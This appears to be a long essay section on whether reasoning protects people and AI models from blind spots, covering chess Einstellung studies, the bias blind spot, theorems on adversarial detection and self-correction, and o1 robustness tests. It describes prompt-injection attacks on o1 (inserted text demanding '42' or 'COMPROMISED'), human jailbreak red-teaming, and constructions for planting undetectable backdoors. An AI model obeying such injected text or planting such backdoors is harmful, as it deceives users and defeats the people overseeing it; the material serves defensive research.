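The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar idea comes to mind first and keeps people from considering better ones. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, trace it to a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. Participants first solved five puzzles by the same method. Over 80 percent then kept missing a much shorter method when either would work. The last puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method, and 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of people who had skipped the first five.

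Luchins's participants were not experts after five puzzles, so Bilalić and colleagues tested 34 strong chess players. The players saw a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. One is the smothered mate, a five-move queen sacrifice that young players learn. The other is less familiar and takes three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win, set no time limit and had the players think aloud. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move mate got a second version, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

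The last column of the table gives the predictions of 12 other strong players, who had seen both solutions.

| Level | Players | Found the three-move mate | Found it once the smothered mate was gone | Predicted to find it at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not needed | No prediction |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% | 59% |

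All 23 players who missed the three-move mate found it in the second version, so they did have the skill. To measure how much the familiar idea had hurt their performance, the researchers gave the second version to weaker players. None of the average tournament players found the mate, which matched the Candidate Masters' result on the first version. Across the levels below grandmaster, the familiar mate lowered performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance in a normal game.

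The players who failed searched about as long as those who succeeded. They looked for a median of 8 or 9 seconds before declaring the smothered mate the shortest win, while those who succeeded needed 7 to 10. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by the same researchers, tracked eye movements to see what players do in that time, and *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) later described the results. A new group of Candidate Masters all missed the three-move mate, and all said they had looked for it. But they looked mostly at the squares that matter for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the three-move mate. Another group, which saw only the second version, looked at both sets of squares equally at first and moved to the right ones shortly before finding the answer.

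KataGo's search has a similar problem, because the network that misevaluates a ring of stones also selects the moves to examine. In both cases, the first judgement guides the search that is supposed to test it. The eye movements also show that people's sincere reports of looking for alternatives are poor evidence that they are doing so.

The grandmasters' results support the argument from reasoning. They also saw the smothered mate first, but they found the shorter win within seconds. Being asked for the shortest win was a hint that the obvious one might not be it, but the weaker players had the same hint. Still, there were only six grandmasters, and nobody had chosen the position to fool them. An opponent trying to fool grandmasters would look for a win as unfamiliar to them as this one was to Candidate Masters.

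Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, replicated the effect and found that it nearly disappears when the familiar move is a blunder. They had 17 experts and 17 unrated club players choose White's best move in four test positions, mixed in with eight others, with up to three minutes for each. Every test position contained a familiar attacking move that seemed to lead to checkmate but did not, because one of Black's pieces was in the way. In one position the familiar move was decent, and 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 club players chose it. In the other three, where it was a blunder, no expert played it and most club players avoided it.

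Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback. A player who calculates a few moves ahead sees the familiar idea fail and has a reason to look for another move, while a decent move gives no such warning. KataGo's search stopped the passing attack in much the same way, because the refutation was close enough for the search to find. The comparison includes only one position where the familiar move was decent, so other features of that position may have contributed.

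They also caution that time spent looking at the familiar area is not always a sign of being stuck. Experts who found the best move kept glancing back there, briefly and often, apparently to work out how their new plan would affect the pieces in that area.

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss a second. Researchers disagree about whether this has the same cause as the effect seen in chess.

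### Rating one's own biases

A player who knew about the Einstellung effect might still miss it in their own play, because people tend to apply knowledge of biases to others more than to themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

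Students at a selective university might be right about that. A second group of 30 students compared themselves with their own classmates, and the gap was smaller but still there. They rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport found the same tendency. The members of a group can't on average be less biased than the group's average, so some of these people were wrong about themselves, though we can't tell which from the surveys. In another study, people who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about the general tendency to do this.

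*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The main effect replicated well. After reading about the better-than-average tendency, 79 percent of 43 students and 82 percent of 621 American adults denied that it had distorted their own ratings. Some of them were presumably right, since many people are better than average at something.

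One of the original findings did not replicate. The Stanford students had rated themselves about as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and over-optimistic planning. Pronin and colleagues concluded that people judge themselves more fairly when a failing has visible consequences. In the larger replication samples, people rated themselves better than others on these failings too, although the gap was only about a third as large as for biases. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

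Intelligence doesn't seem to shrink the blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that the blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking. *The New Yorker* took this to mean that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, objected that West and colleagues had written that most biases are weaker in more able people.

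West and colleagues had relied on test scores that participants reported themselves, and a later study of the same kind found no consistent link between ability and the blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested ability directly in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In both, more able people tended to have a slightly larger blind spot (r = 0.20). In the second experiment, participants also did tasks measuring six biases. More able people showed less of three of them. But for five of the six, the size of people's blind spot about a bias had no detectable relation to how strongly they showed it, so self-ratings were little help in predicting which biases someone would show.

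Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants first read that people show a certain tendency, then rate how much the average person shows it. The natural answer is "a good deal", which participants can give without claiming anything about themselves. Consistent with this explanation, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50 percent gave themselves one.

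In a related finding, people tend to think their own lives are less predictable than other people's. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, a set of three replications, found a considerably smaller effect than the original study did, and the effect largely disappeared when participants rated themselves and others together. The bias blind spot is more robust, since it appears even when people make both ratings one after the other.

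Experience in a field that trains people to look for bias doesn't obviously help either. *Biases in ecological research* reports a survey in which scientists rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in other people's. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists.

All of these are opinions about tendencies, which people gave at leisure. They are weaker evidence about whether people notice errors than the chess experiments, where players had an error in front of them and a reason to look for it.

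### Attacks developed on models of people

One objection in the debate about KataGo was that nobody can freeze a human and replay the same game millions of times. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had found a partial workaround in 2020. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they trained an adversary against neural networks that model how people choose, then tested it on real people. In one task, participants made a series of choices for rewards, which the adversary set before each choice. The other two tasks involved holding back a response and making decisions in a social game. The paper reports that the adversary succeeded in all three.

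So an attacker can practise on a model of people instead of on a person. This weakens both the claim that humans only look robust because nobody can attack them properly and the claim that they would withstand such attacks. But the tasks were simple, and someone who sees only a stream of rewards has little reason to suspect that an opponent is arranging them. The results don't show that a similar adversary could beat a Go professional who has time to think about what the opponent is doing.

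In other experiments, which gave people more to reason about, researchers altered the explanations that accompanied an AI system's recommendations. This pushed people towards particular decisions, often without their noticing anything odd. Chess players do something similar. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that their preparation for world championship matches includes moves that aren't objectively best but lead a human opponent into trouble.

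Altered images allow a more direct comparison of people and neural networks, because researchers can test both on the same picture. They compute small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), a classifier correctly labels a picture as a vase, but labels one altered copy a cat and another a truck, both with high confidence. People looked at two such copies and had to say which was more like a cat. Neither copy looks anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary.

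Their choices were still slightly biased towards the copy that the classifier called a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by FAR AI, one of the researchers put the bias at 2 to 3 percent for a very small alteration and said that it grew with larger ones. People and networks therefore share some of the same sensitivity, but the alteration makes the classifier confidently wrong, while a person still sees a vase and leans only a little towards "cat" when forced to choose.

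Time probably explains part of the difference. An earlier experiment, from 2018, also found that altered images influenced what people reported seeing, but it showed the images very briefly because people make so few mistakes with longer exposures that a subtle effect is hard to measure. A short exposure also leaves less time for later stages of vision to feed back to earlier ones, so the remaining processing is thought to be more like a single pass through an artificial network. This fits the argument from reasoning, since further processing seems to correct most errors in a first impression. However, the small bias that people couldn't feel suggests that the correction is incomplete.

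### What gets people out

In the chess experiment with the smothered mate, 11 of the 34 experts got past the familiar idea just by thinking. The other 23, about two thirds, got past it only after the experimenters moved a bishop so that the idea no longer worked. The share who succeeded by thinking alone would have been lower in a sample with fewer grandmasters. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring private reflection.

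Outside help can be slow to work. Players who had failed on the first version took 78 seconds to solve the second, while equally strong players who hadn't tried the first took 37. Bilalić and colleagues also cite experiments on insight puzzles in which people kept returning to a method that had repeatedly failed. Pronin and colleagues remark, from their own experience with deadlines, that admitting they were too optimistic last time doesn't stop them from making another unrealistic promise. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that some people suffer the same manipulation again and again without adapting, and gave abusive relationships as an extreme case.

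People can also remember only a narrow lesson from a failure. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which 10 of 12 chess players saw a smothered mate and missed two shorter wins. Half the players then practised positions that used one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they returned to the original position, each group found the win it had practised and missed the other. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on some ring positions, and it lost to a larger ring.

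But people can also learn from an explanation. Once the 12 players who made the predictions had seen the three-move mate, it looked so easy that one of them told the researchers to find a harder problem. Most Masters had missed the solution, yet it took only moments to explain. Go players learn defences from each other in the same way, so most of those who are protected never noticed the weakness themselves.

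Other people may also be better placed to notice an error. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed that people judge their own bias by searching their thoughts for improper motives, which they seldom find, but judge other people's bias by their behaviour. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version of this difference. Their participants said they relied more on behaviour than on thoughts in both cases, and somewhat more so when judging others. People can also exaggerate the biases of others, so a critic will raise some false alarms.

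Bilalić and colleagues tested each player alone, so their results don't show how much discussion would have helped. The effect would probably have depended on who took part. Eleven Candidate Masters comparing answers would have found that they all agreed on the smothered mate, which might well have made them more confident. A single grandmaster in the group could have shown them the shorter win in a few seconds. Several copies of one language model that check each other's work could be in the same position as the Candidate Masters without a grandmaster.

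## Mathematical results on detecting and correcting one's own errors

The chess experts who looked for a shorter mate checked their answer with the same habits that had produced it. Arithmetic can partly show how much such a check can achieve. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also proved theorems about when a fallible program can detect its own mistakes or make them harmless without detecting them.

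### A check with errors of its own

Suppose a system answers wrongly on a share e of inputs, and its own check misses a share m of those errors. If the system withholds or repairs every error the check catches, it still gives wrong answers on a share e × m of inputs. With e = 2 percent and m = 10 percent, that is 0.2 percent, a tenth of the original rate. But the check can also flag correct answers. If it flags 5 percent of them, false alarms make up 4.9 percent of all answers and caught errors make up 1.8 percent, so nearly three in four flags are false.

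The check may still be worthwhile in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an input where the answer is wrong and the check misses the error. Trying ordinary inputs at random would take about 500 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.002). A much better check, with m = 0.1 percent, would raise that to 50,000, which is still not many for a computer, and an attacker that learns from its failures may need far fewer. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the same input, and the system's failure rate against this attacker is then close to 100 percent. The worst case therefore depends on whether such inputs exist and how hard they are to find.

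The value of m also doesn't show which errors the check misses. Suppose 90 percent of the errors are random slips, of which the check misses 1 percent. The other 10 percent come from a blind spot that the system and the check share because they had the same training, and the check misses all of those. Then m is 10.9 percent, close to the 10 percent above. If the misses were independent, a second check of the same quality would cut the wrong answers from 0.22 percent to about 0.02 percent. But if the second check shares the blind spot too, the rate falls only to 0.20 percent. Even a hundred such checks would leave the rate at 0.20 percent, and an attacker who exploits only the blind spot would get past all of them.

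Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate is substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It is also higher for models that are individually more accurate, so better models seem to be converging on the same mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites similar findings for panels of language-model judges, which share errors because of their common training. If the errors of k judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel's effective sample size is about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges.

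Judges from different developers can do better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares how well three leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, check whether an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. That could still be more than chance, since two independent judges that each err on 10 percent of items would share only about 5 percent of their combined errors. The items were also not chosen to fool all three judges at once.

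### Why noticing is nearly as hard as being right

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who can reliably detect such inputs can also, in principle, classify them correctly, as long as the alterations are half as large. Gleave thought it plausible that noticing an attack is much easier than achieving full robustness, but the theorem makes this doubtful for this common kind of attack.

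In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust around an original input x, out to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and never mislabels an altered version within that distance. It may reject the altered versions but not x, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so to be robust it must label every altered version within that distance correctly.

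Now suppose that a detector is robust around x out to ε, and that an attacker has moved x to a new input z at most ε/2 away. Tramèr builds a classifier that handles z in two steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label. It must be correct, because z is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

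The search in the second step always succeeds, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the classifier labels z correctly. A similar argument shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but can correct only one.

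Step 2 is impractical for a neural network, because nobody can search all the inputs near z. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem mainly to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by data, and nobody knew how to improve them with more computing time. A detector that implied a far better classifier than any known, even an impractically slow one, would therefore be a surprising breakthrough. Twelve of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. One reportedly achieved 75 percent accuracy against alterations of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them. Where researchers had proved their robustness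 figures mathematically, the results fitted the theorem closely, with 39 percent for a classifier and 37 percent for a detector at twice the distance.

Noticing an altered input is therefore somewhat easier than answering it correctly, by a factor of two in the size of the alteration. But the theorem requires a measure of distance and applies only to inputs close to a natural one. It doesn't cover an image in which the attacker has pasted a patch over one area, because the usual way of measuring patches does not behave like a distance. Gleave's hope also remains open for Go, where the attacker builds an unusual position over a hundred moves.

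### When abstention comes with a guarantee

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser co-wrote several of the other main results. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any input, however far from the training data. An attacker who finds a single error can therefore submit it again and again. A system that examines one input at a time can't detect this, because it finds nothing wrong with any single input. The only sign of the attack is that so many similar inputs arrive together.

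In their setting, the correct labels follow some rule from a known class. The VC dimension of the class, d, measures how flexible it is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The learner receives n labelled examples from ordinary use and picks a rule h that fits them all. An attacker who knows everything, including h and the learner's code, then chooses n test inputs. The learner sees all n test inputs, without labels, before it answers, and may abstain on any of them.

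Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a rival rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch. The training data can't show which rule is right, so the learner abstains wherever the two disagree, then looks for another rival. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the process ends after at most 1/ε rounds.

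To see why few errors remain, suppose the algorithm stopped while h was still wrong on more than ε of the batch. The true rule fits every training example and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong, so it would be a rival of the kind the algorithm searches for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source.

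With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs that it would reject are both at most

√((2d/n) · log 2n) + (1/n) · log(1/δ),

with logarithms to base 2. For d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, this comes to about 2 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes of rules, no method can do much better than √(d/n).

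This makes "I should doubt myself here" precise. The learner doubts its answer where another explanation fits all its experience equally well and where suspiciously many cases have turned up. But the guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the correct labels don't change between training and use, and that the learner knows a class of rules containing the true one. For a network with billions of weights, d is so large that the bound exceeds 100 percent unless there are even more examples.

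The guarantee also limits errors only as a share of a batch. Two percent of a million is 20,000 errors, so an attacker who needs only one success can still get it, but cannot repeat it without limit. KataGo would have been a good candidate for this protection, since the attacker's training games would have looked very strange as a batch. The attacker can still cause abstentions, and the learner may reject a share of the batch as high as its normal rejection rate plus the share of inputs the attacker has changed.

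### Computing after the attack arrives

Tramèr's slow classifier does all its extra computation after it receives the input, much as a reasoning model does. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that for some tasks this kind of computation makes a system more robust than any fixed model could be.

In their setting, a defender trains a model and publishes it. An attacker studies the model and then sends a batch of questions. A fixed defence must answer with the published model, while an active defence can do more computation after seeing the questions. Either defence also succeeds if it can tell the attacker's batch from a natural one. The researchers constructed a task, with many valid answers to each question, that has an active defence but no fixed one. If S is the training budget, the active defence needs only about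 √S of further computation, ignoring factors that depend on input length. It works against attackers with budgets as large as S, whereas no fixed model trained on the same budget works even against attackers with much smaller budgets.

This is direct mathematical support for the argument from reasoning, though the task is artificial and the proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools. The result also depends on a limit on the published model's size, because without one the defender could build the extra computation into the model.

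Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands every attacker with up to roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or a single attack that fools every defender with up to roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or both. Where the attack exists, a defender within that limit can neither answer correctly nor notice that anything is unusual, however it uses its resources. The researchers used public-key encryption to construct tasks that have such an attack. So whether thinking for longer can help depends on the task and on how much computation the attacker has. No one has proved which kind of task most real ones resemble.

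### Flaws that inspection cannot find

A system might also look for its blind spots in advance by testing itself or examining its own weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that some flaws would escape any such search. These flaws are backdoors that a dishonest developer plants on purpose. Anyone who holds a secret key can then make the model give the wrong answer by slightly changing any input.

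Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can verify. The developer adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer whenever the signature is valid. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. The construction works with any training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who read the model's code might notice the signature check.

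The second construction hides the flaw even from people who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that adds up many cosine waves. An honest developer chooses the waves' directions at random and then trains the weight given to each wave. A dishonest developer instead draws the directions from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the total and flips the classifier's answer. To tell the rigged directions from honest ones, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. The developer needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data.

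The second theorem applies to every efficient method of inspection, including a system's examination of its own weights, so that would fail as well. The result also limits what testing can certify. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, the altered classifier would have a failure close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust one.

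The proof for full inspection covers small networks with a single hidden layer. Natural blind spots also have no key, unlike planted ones. Anyone can exploit a natural blind spot by searching for it, and the cyclic attack came out of an ordinary training run. The theorem therefore shows that self-inspection can't find every possible flaw, but it isn't evidence that self-inspection would miss natural ones.

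Many planted flaws are also easier to uncover. Attackers usually plant them in language models by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this can't give the attacker the advantage of a secret key. If training on a set of labelled examples makes a model respond to a hidden trigger, the training procedure has learned from those examples what counts as a trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too, so the attacker can't avoid this by choosing a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

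Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger in use, and an attacker who seldom uses it may not leave enough.

### Random self-correction

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) shows how to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very probably right on every input, without looking for the inputs on which the original program fails.

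The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose that P is a program meant to compute f, and that it is wrong on 1 percent of inputs. The user does not know which ones. An attacker does, and chooses x from among them. Instead of running P on x, the user picks r at random from all possible inputs and computes

P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right both times, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). Since r is random, P(r) is wrong 1 percent of the time. P(x + r) is also wrong 1 percent of the time, because x + r is random too: adding a fixed x to every possible r only rearranges the possible inputs (numbers past the end of the range wrap around to the beginning). The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore at most 2 percent for every x, including those on which P always fails.

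For example, let f(x) be the last two digits of 7 × x, for x from 0 to 99, and suppose that P's only mistake is returning 0 instead of 75 for x = 25. If the user draws r = 40, then P(65) = 55 and P(40) = 80. The difference is −25, which wraps around to the correct answer, 75. Only two of the hundred possible values of r give a wrong result: r = 25, where P(r) is wrong, and r = 0, where P(x + r) is wrong.

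Repeating the trial quickly reduces the remaining error. If the user runs three independent trials and takes the majority answer, the result can be wrong only if at least two trials fail, which has a probability of at most 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. With five trials, the probability is below 0.01 percent.

The attacker fails here because choosing x no longer determines which inputs P receives. Both calls use the same program, with the same training and flaws, but the 2 percent bound holds even if their failures coincide. However, the attacker must choose x without knowing r, and P's errors must not change in response to r.

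The user also has to know that P is right on most inputs, so Blum and colleagues combined the corrector with a tester. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the user can make both as reliable as desired. For a linear function, the tester picks random x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A program that nearly always passes must be close to some linear function, and a further check shows whether that function is the right one. The survey *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* relates testing to error detection, and self-correction to error correction, in the codes from Tramèr's analogy.

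The method extends to any function that is random self-reducible. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines a function f as random self-reducible if f(x) can be worked out from f's values at random points, by a calculation much faster than computing f itself. Not every function has this property. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), experts had to work out each reduction by hand, and existing methods used only a few kinds of query, such as x + r, x − r and x · r.

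### Removing a flaw without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) applied random self-correction to planted backdoors, including undetectable ones. They compare it to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simple formula doesn't carry over directly to machine learning, where inputs are often points in a bounded region that doesn't wrap around. Subtracting a random point from x can then give a point outside the region, or one where the attacker has corrupted the model. So Goldwasser and colleagues devised a way to draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point on its own is just like a random ordinary input, so the model is probably right about both. If the true function is close to linear, the answers at those two points determine the answer at x. The procedure repeats this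 with new pairs and takes the median, so a few bad pairs don't spoil the result.

The two points are usually far from x, so extending the line to x magnifies small inaccuracies by a factor roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. But the procedure needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The researchers extended it to polynomials by using more points on the line. They also have a method for functions of bits that are dominated by a few strong patterns, including shallow decision trees. It uses queries to identify those patterns, then measures their strength again with fresh labelled data to produce an entire clean model.

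All of these methods require the model to be accurate on average, which its owner can measure with a modest number of examples. They assume nothing else about the model, but they do assume that the true function has a suitable structure and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the region. The methods fail without any structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answer to one question gives no information about the answers to others, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new labelled examples and starting again.

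Randomised smoothing, a popular defence, resembles the self-corrector but is much weaker. It adds random noise to the input several times and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors includes a version that neutralises any backdoor whose alterations are much smaller than the noise, as long as the true function is reasonably smooth. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations. A developer who wants to control the answer at one particular input can also corrupt the model throughout the area around it while barely changing the average accuracy. Smoothing queries the model only near that input, so all of its queries can fall inside the corrupted area, whereas the self-corrector can query the model anywhere.

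### Whether rephrasing could do the same

Random self-correction turns average-case correctness into worst-case correctness, which a superhuman Go engine lacks. The symmetries of the Go board are not enough to correct the engine's blind spot for cycles. A board has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), and a position has the same value in all of them, so an engine could evaluate all eight versions and combine the results. This would help if the blind spot were confined to one corner of the board, but rotating or reflecting a position preserves any cycle in it, so the engine would misjudge all eight versions. A true self-corrector would have to replace the position with random ones that were no more likely than any others to contain a cycle, then work out the original's value from theirs, and nobody knows how to do this in Go.

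Rephrasing a question in words usually has the same problem. Someone who sees only x + r learns nothing about x, because every x was equally likely to produce that number, but someone who sees only a good paraphrase learns almost everything about the original question, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing can therefore help when a model's mistake depends on the wording, but a mistake that depends on the meaning will probably survive. Like randomised smoothing, paraphrasing only tests close neighbours of the original question.

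Changing the language can go further than paraphrasing. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this by having models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they agreed on the same wrong meaning 25.23 percent of the time on one set of tasks and 10.07 percent on another. When the translations were into different languages, the rates fell to 21.88 and 5.72 percent. Changing the language therefore reduced agreement on wrong meanings, but about 87 percent of it remained on the first set. The tasks were not chosen to cause errors in both languages, as an attacker's would be.

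Some questions allow a random rephrasing. A language model that gets some multiplications wrong could work out 4,817 × 362 as (4,817 + r) × 362 − r × 362, with r drawn at random from a much larger range. This would give nearly the full guarantee if the model can correctly multiply 362 by most numbers of that size. But few of the questions people worry about have this structure. For example, no formula gives the answer to "is this email trying to trick me?" from the answers for random emails.

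Splitting a question into more ordinary parts can partly substitute for a self-corrector. KataGo misjudges a ring of stones as a whole, but a single liberty is no harder to recognise in a ring than anywhere else, so a player who counts liberties one by one can avoid the trap. No theorem bounds the error here, because the attacker still influences which parts come up. The system also has to decide to split the question even when its first answer looks fine. A self-corrector doesn't face that decision because it applies the same procedure to every input, which takes six runs of the program per answer with three trials.

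## Experiments on attacked reasoning models: whether longer thinking protects them

A reasoning model can write down doubts about its own answer, which a Go engine can't do. Researchers can control how long either system thinks, so they can attack the same reasoning model at several settings and see whether the attacks fail more often when it thinks for longer.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported tests of this kind on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They requested different levels of reasoning effort, recorded how much computation the models used, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the wrong behaviour the attacker wants.

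Most of the tasks had unambiguous answers. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem, from simple addition to competition questions. The prompt also contained a marked block of text that the model was instructed to ignore, and the attacker could write anything in this block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to find a fact on a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED" instead.

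Some attacks were fixed and others adaptive. In one adaptive attack, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and got a description of the target's response after each failure.

For an attack of any given strength, the success rate on these tasks generally fell towards zero as thinking time grew. In a few cases it rose first, because the attack aimed to make the model return seven times the correct answer, which the model can't do until it has thought long enough to solve the problem.

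Nobody had trained the models to resist these attacks or told them what kind of attack to expect. The extra thinking came from the same setting people use to get better answers to ordinary questions. These results are therefore the strongest early evidence for the argument from reasoning. o1 became more robust without any change to its weights, whereas KataGo's developers had to train it on ring positions to stop the original ring attack. Zaremba and colleagues point out that making models larger had never brought a comparable gain in robustness.

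One published chain of thought shows this process. The question was 66 × 53, and the block repeatedly gave the answer as 42. The model considered accepting that answer, recalled that it was supposed to ignore the block, did the multiplication and answered 3,498. The doubt appeared before any harm was done, as the argument would lead us to expect.

But the model had help identifying the problem, since the instructions told it which text to distrust. Zaremba and colleagues say that to respond safely under attack, a model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, a rule must exist for the situation, and the model must know the rule and be able to apply it to a case unlike its training data. The experiments show that thinking helps a model apply a rule. They don't test whether thinking helps when the model has misread its input or has no suitable rule, either of which could be a blind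 spot.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview, trying to make it break OpenAI's content rules. They attacked the model at five thinking levels, without knowing which one it was using, until they had 20 successful attacks at each level. The researchers then tried those attacks at the other levels.

| Thinking level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
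|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Longer thinking made the models harder for human testers to attack, but the testers still succeeded at every level. They needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The three levels in between barely differed, and the averages are rough because each rests on 20 successes. Nothing in these results suggests that longer thinking was close to stopping the attacks.

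### Where longer thinking did not help

The main exception was requests for harmful information, where the adaptive attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to the model. Much of the information in these tests also has legitimate uses, so whether an answer breaks the rules depends on the purpose of the request, and even human judges often disagreed. Some of the answers counted as successful attacks may have been ones that OpenAI's rules allow.

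Another result supports this explanation. When the same attacking program tried to make the models break a clear rule, it succeeded less often as they thought longer. So the exception seems to come from the rule's ambiguity and not simply from facing an adaptive attacker. It's still a serious limitation, because thinking about an unclear rule doesn't make it clear, and many of the rules people want AI systems to follow are unclear in borderline cases.

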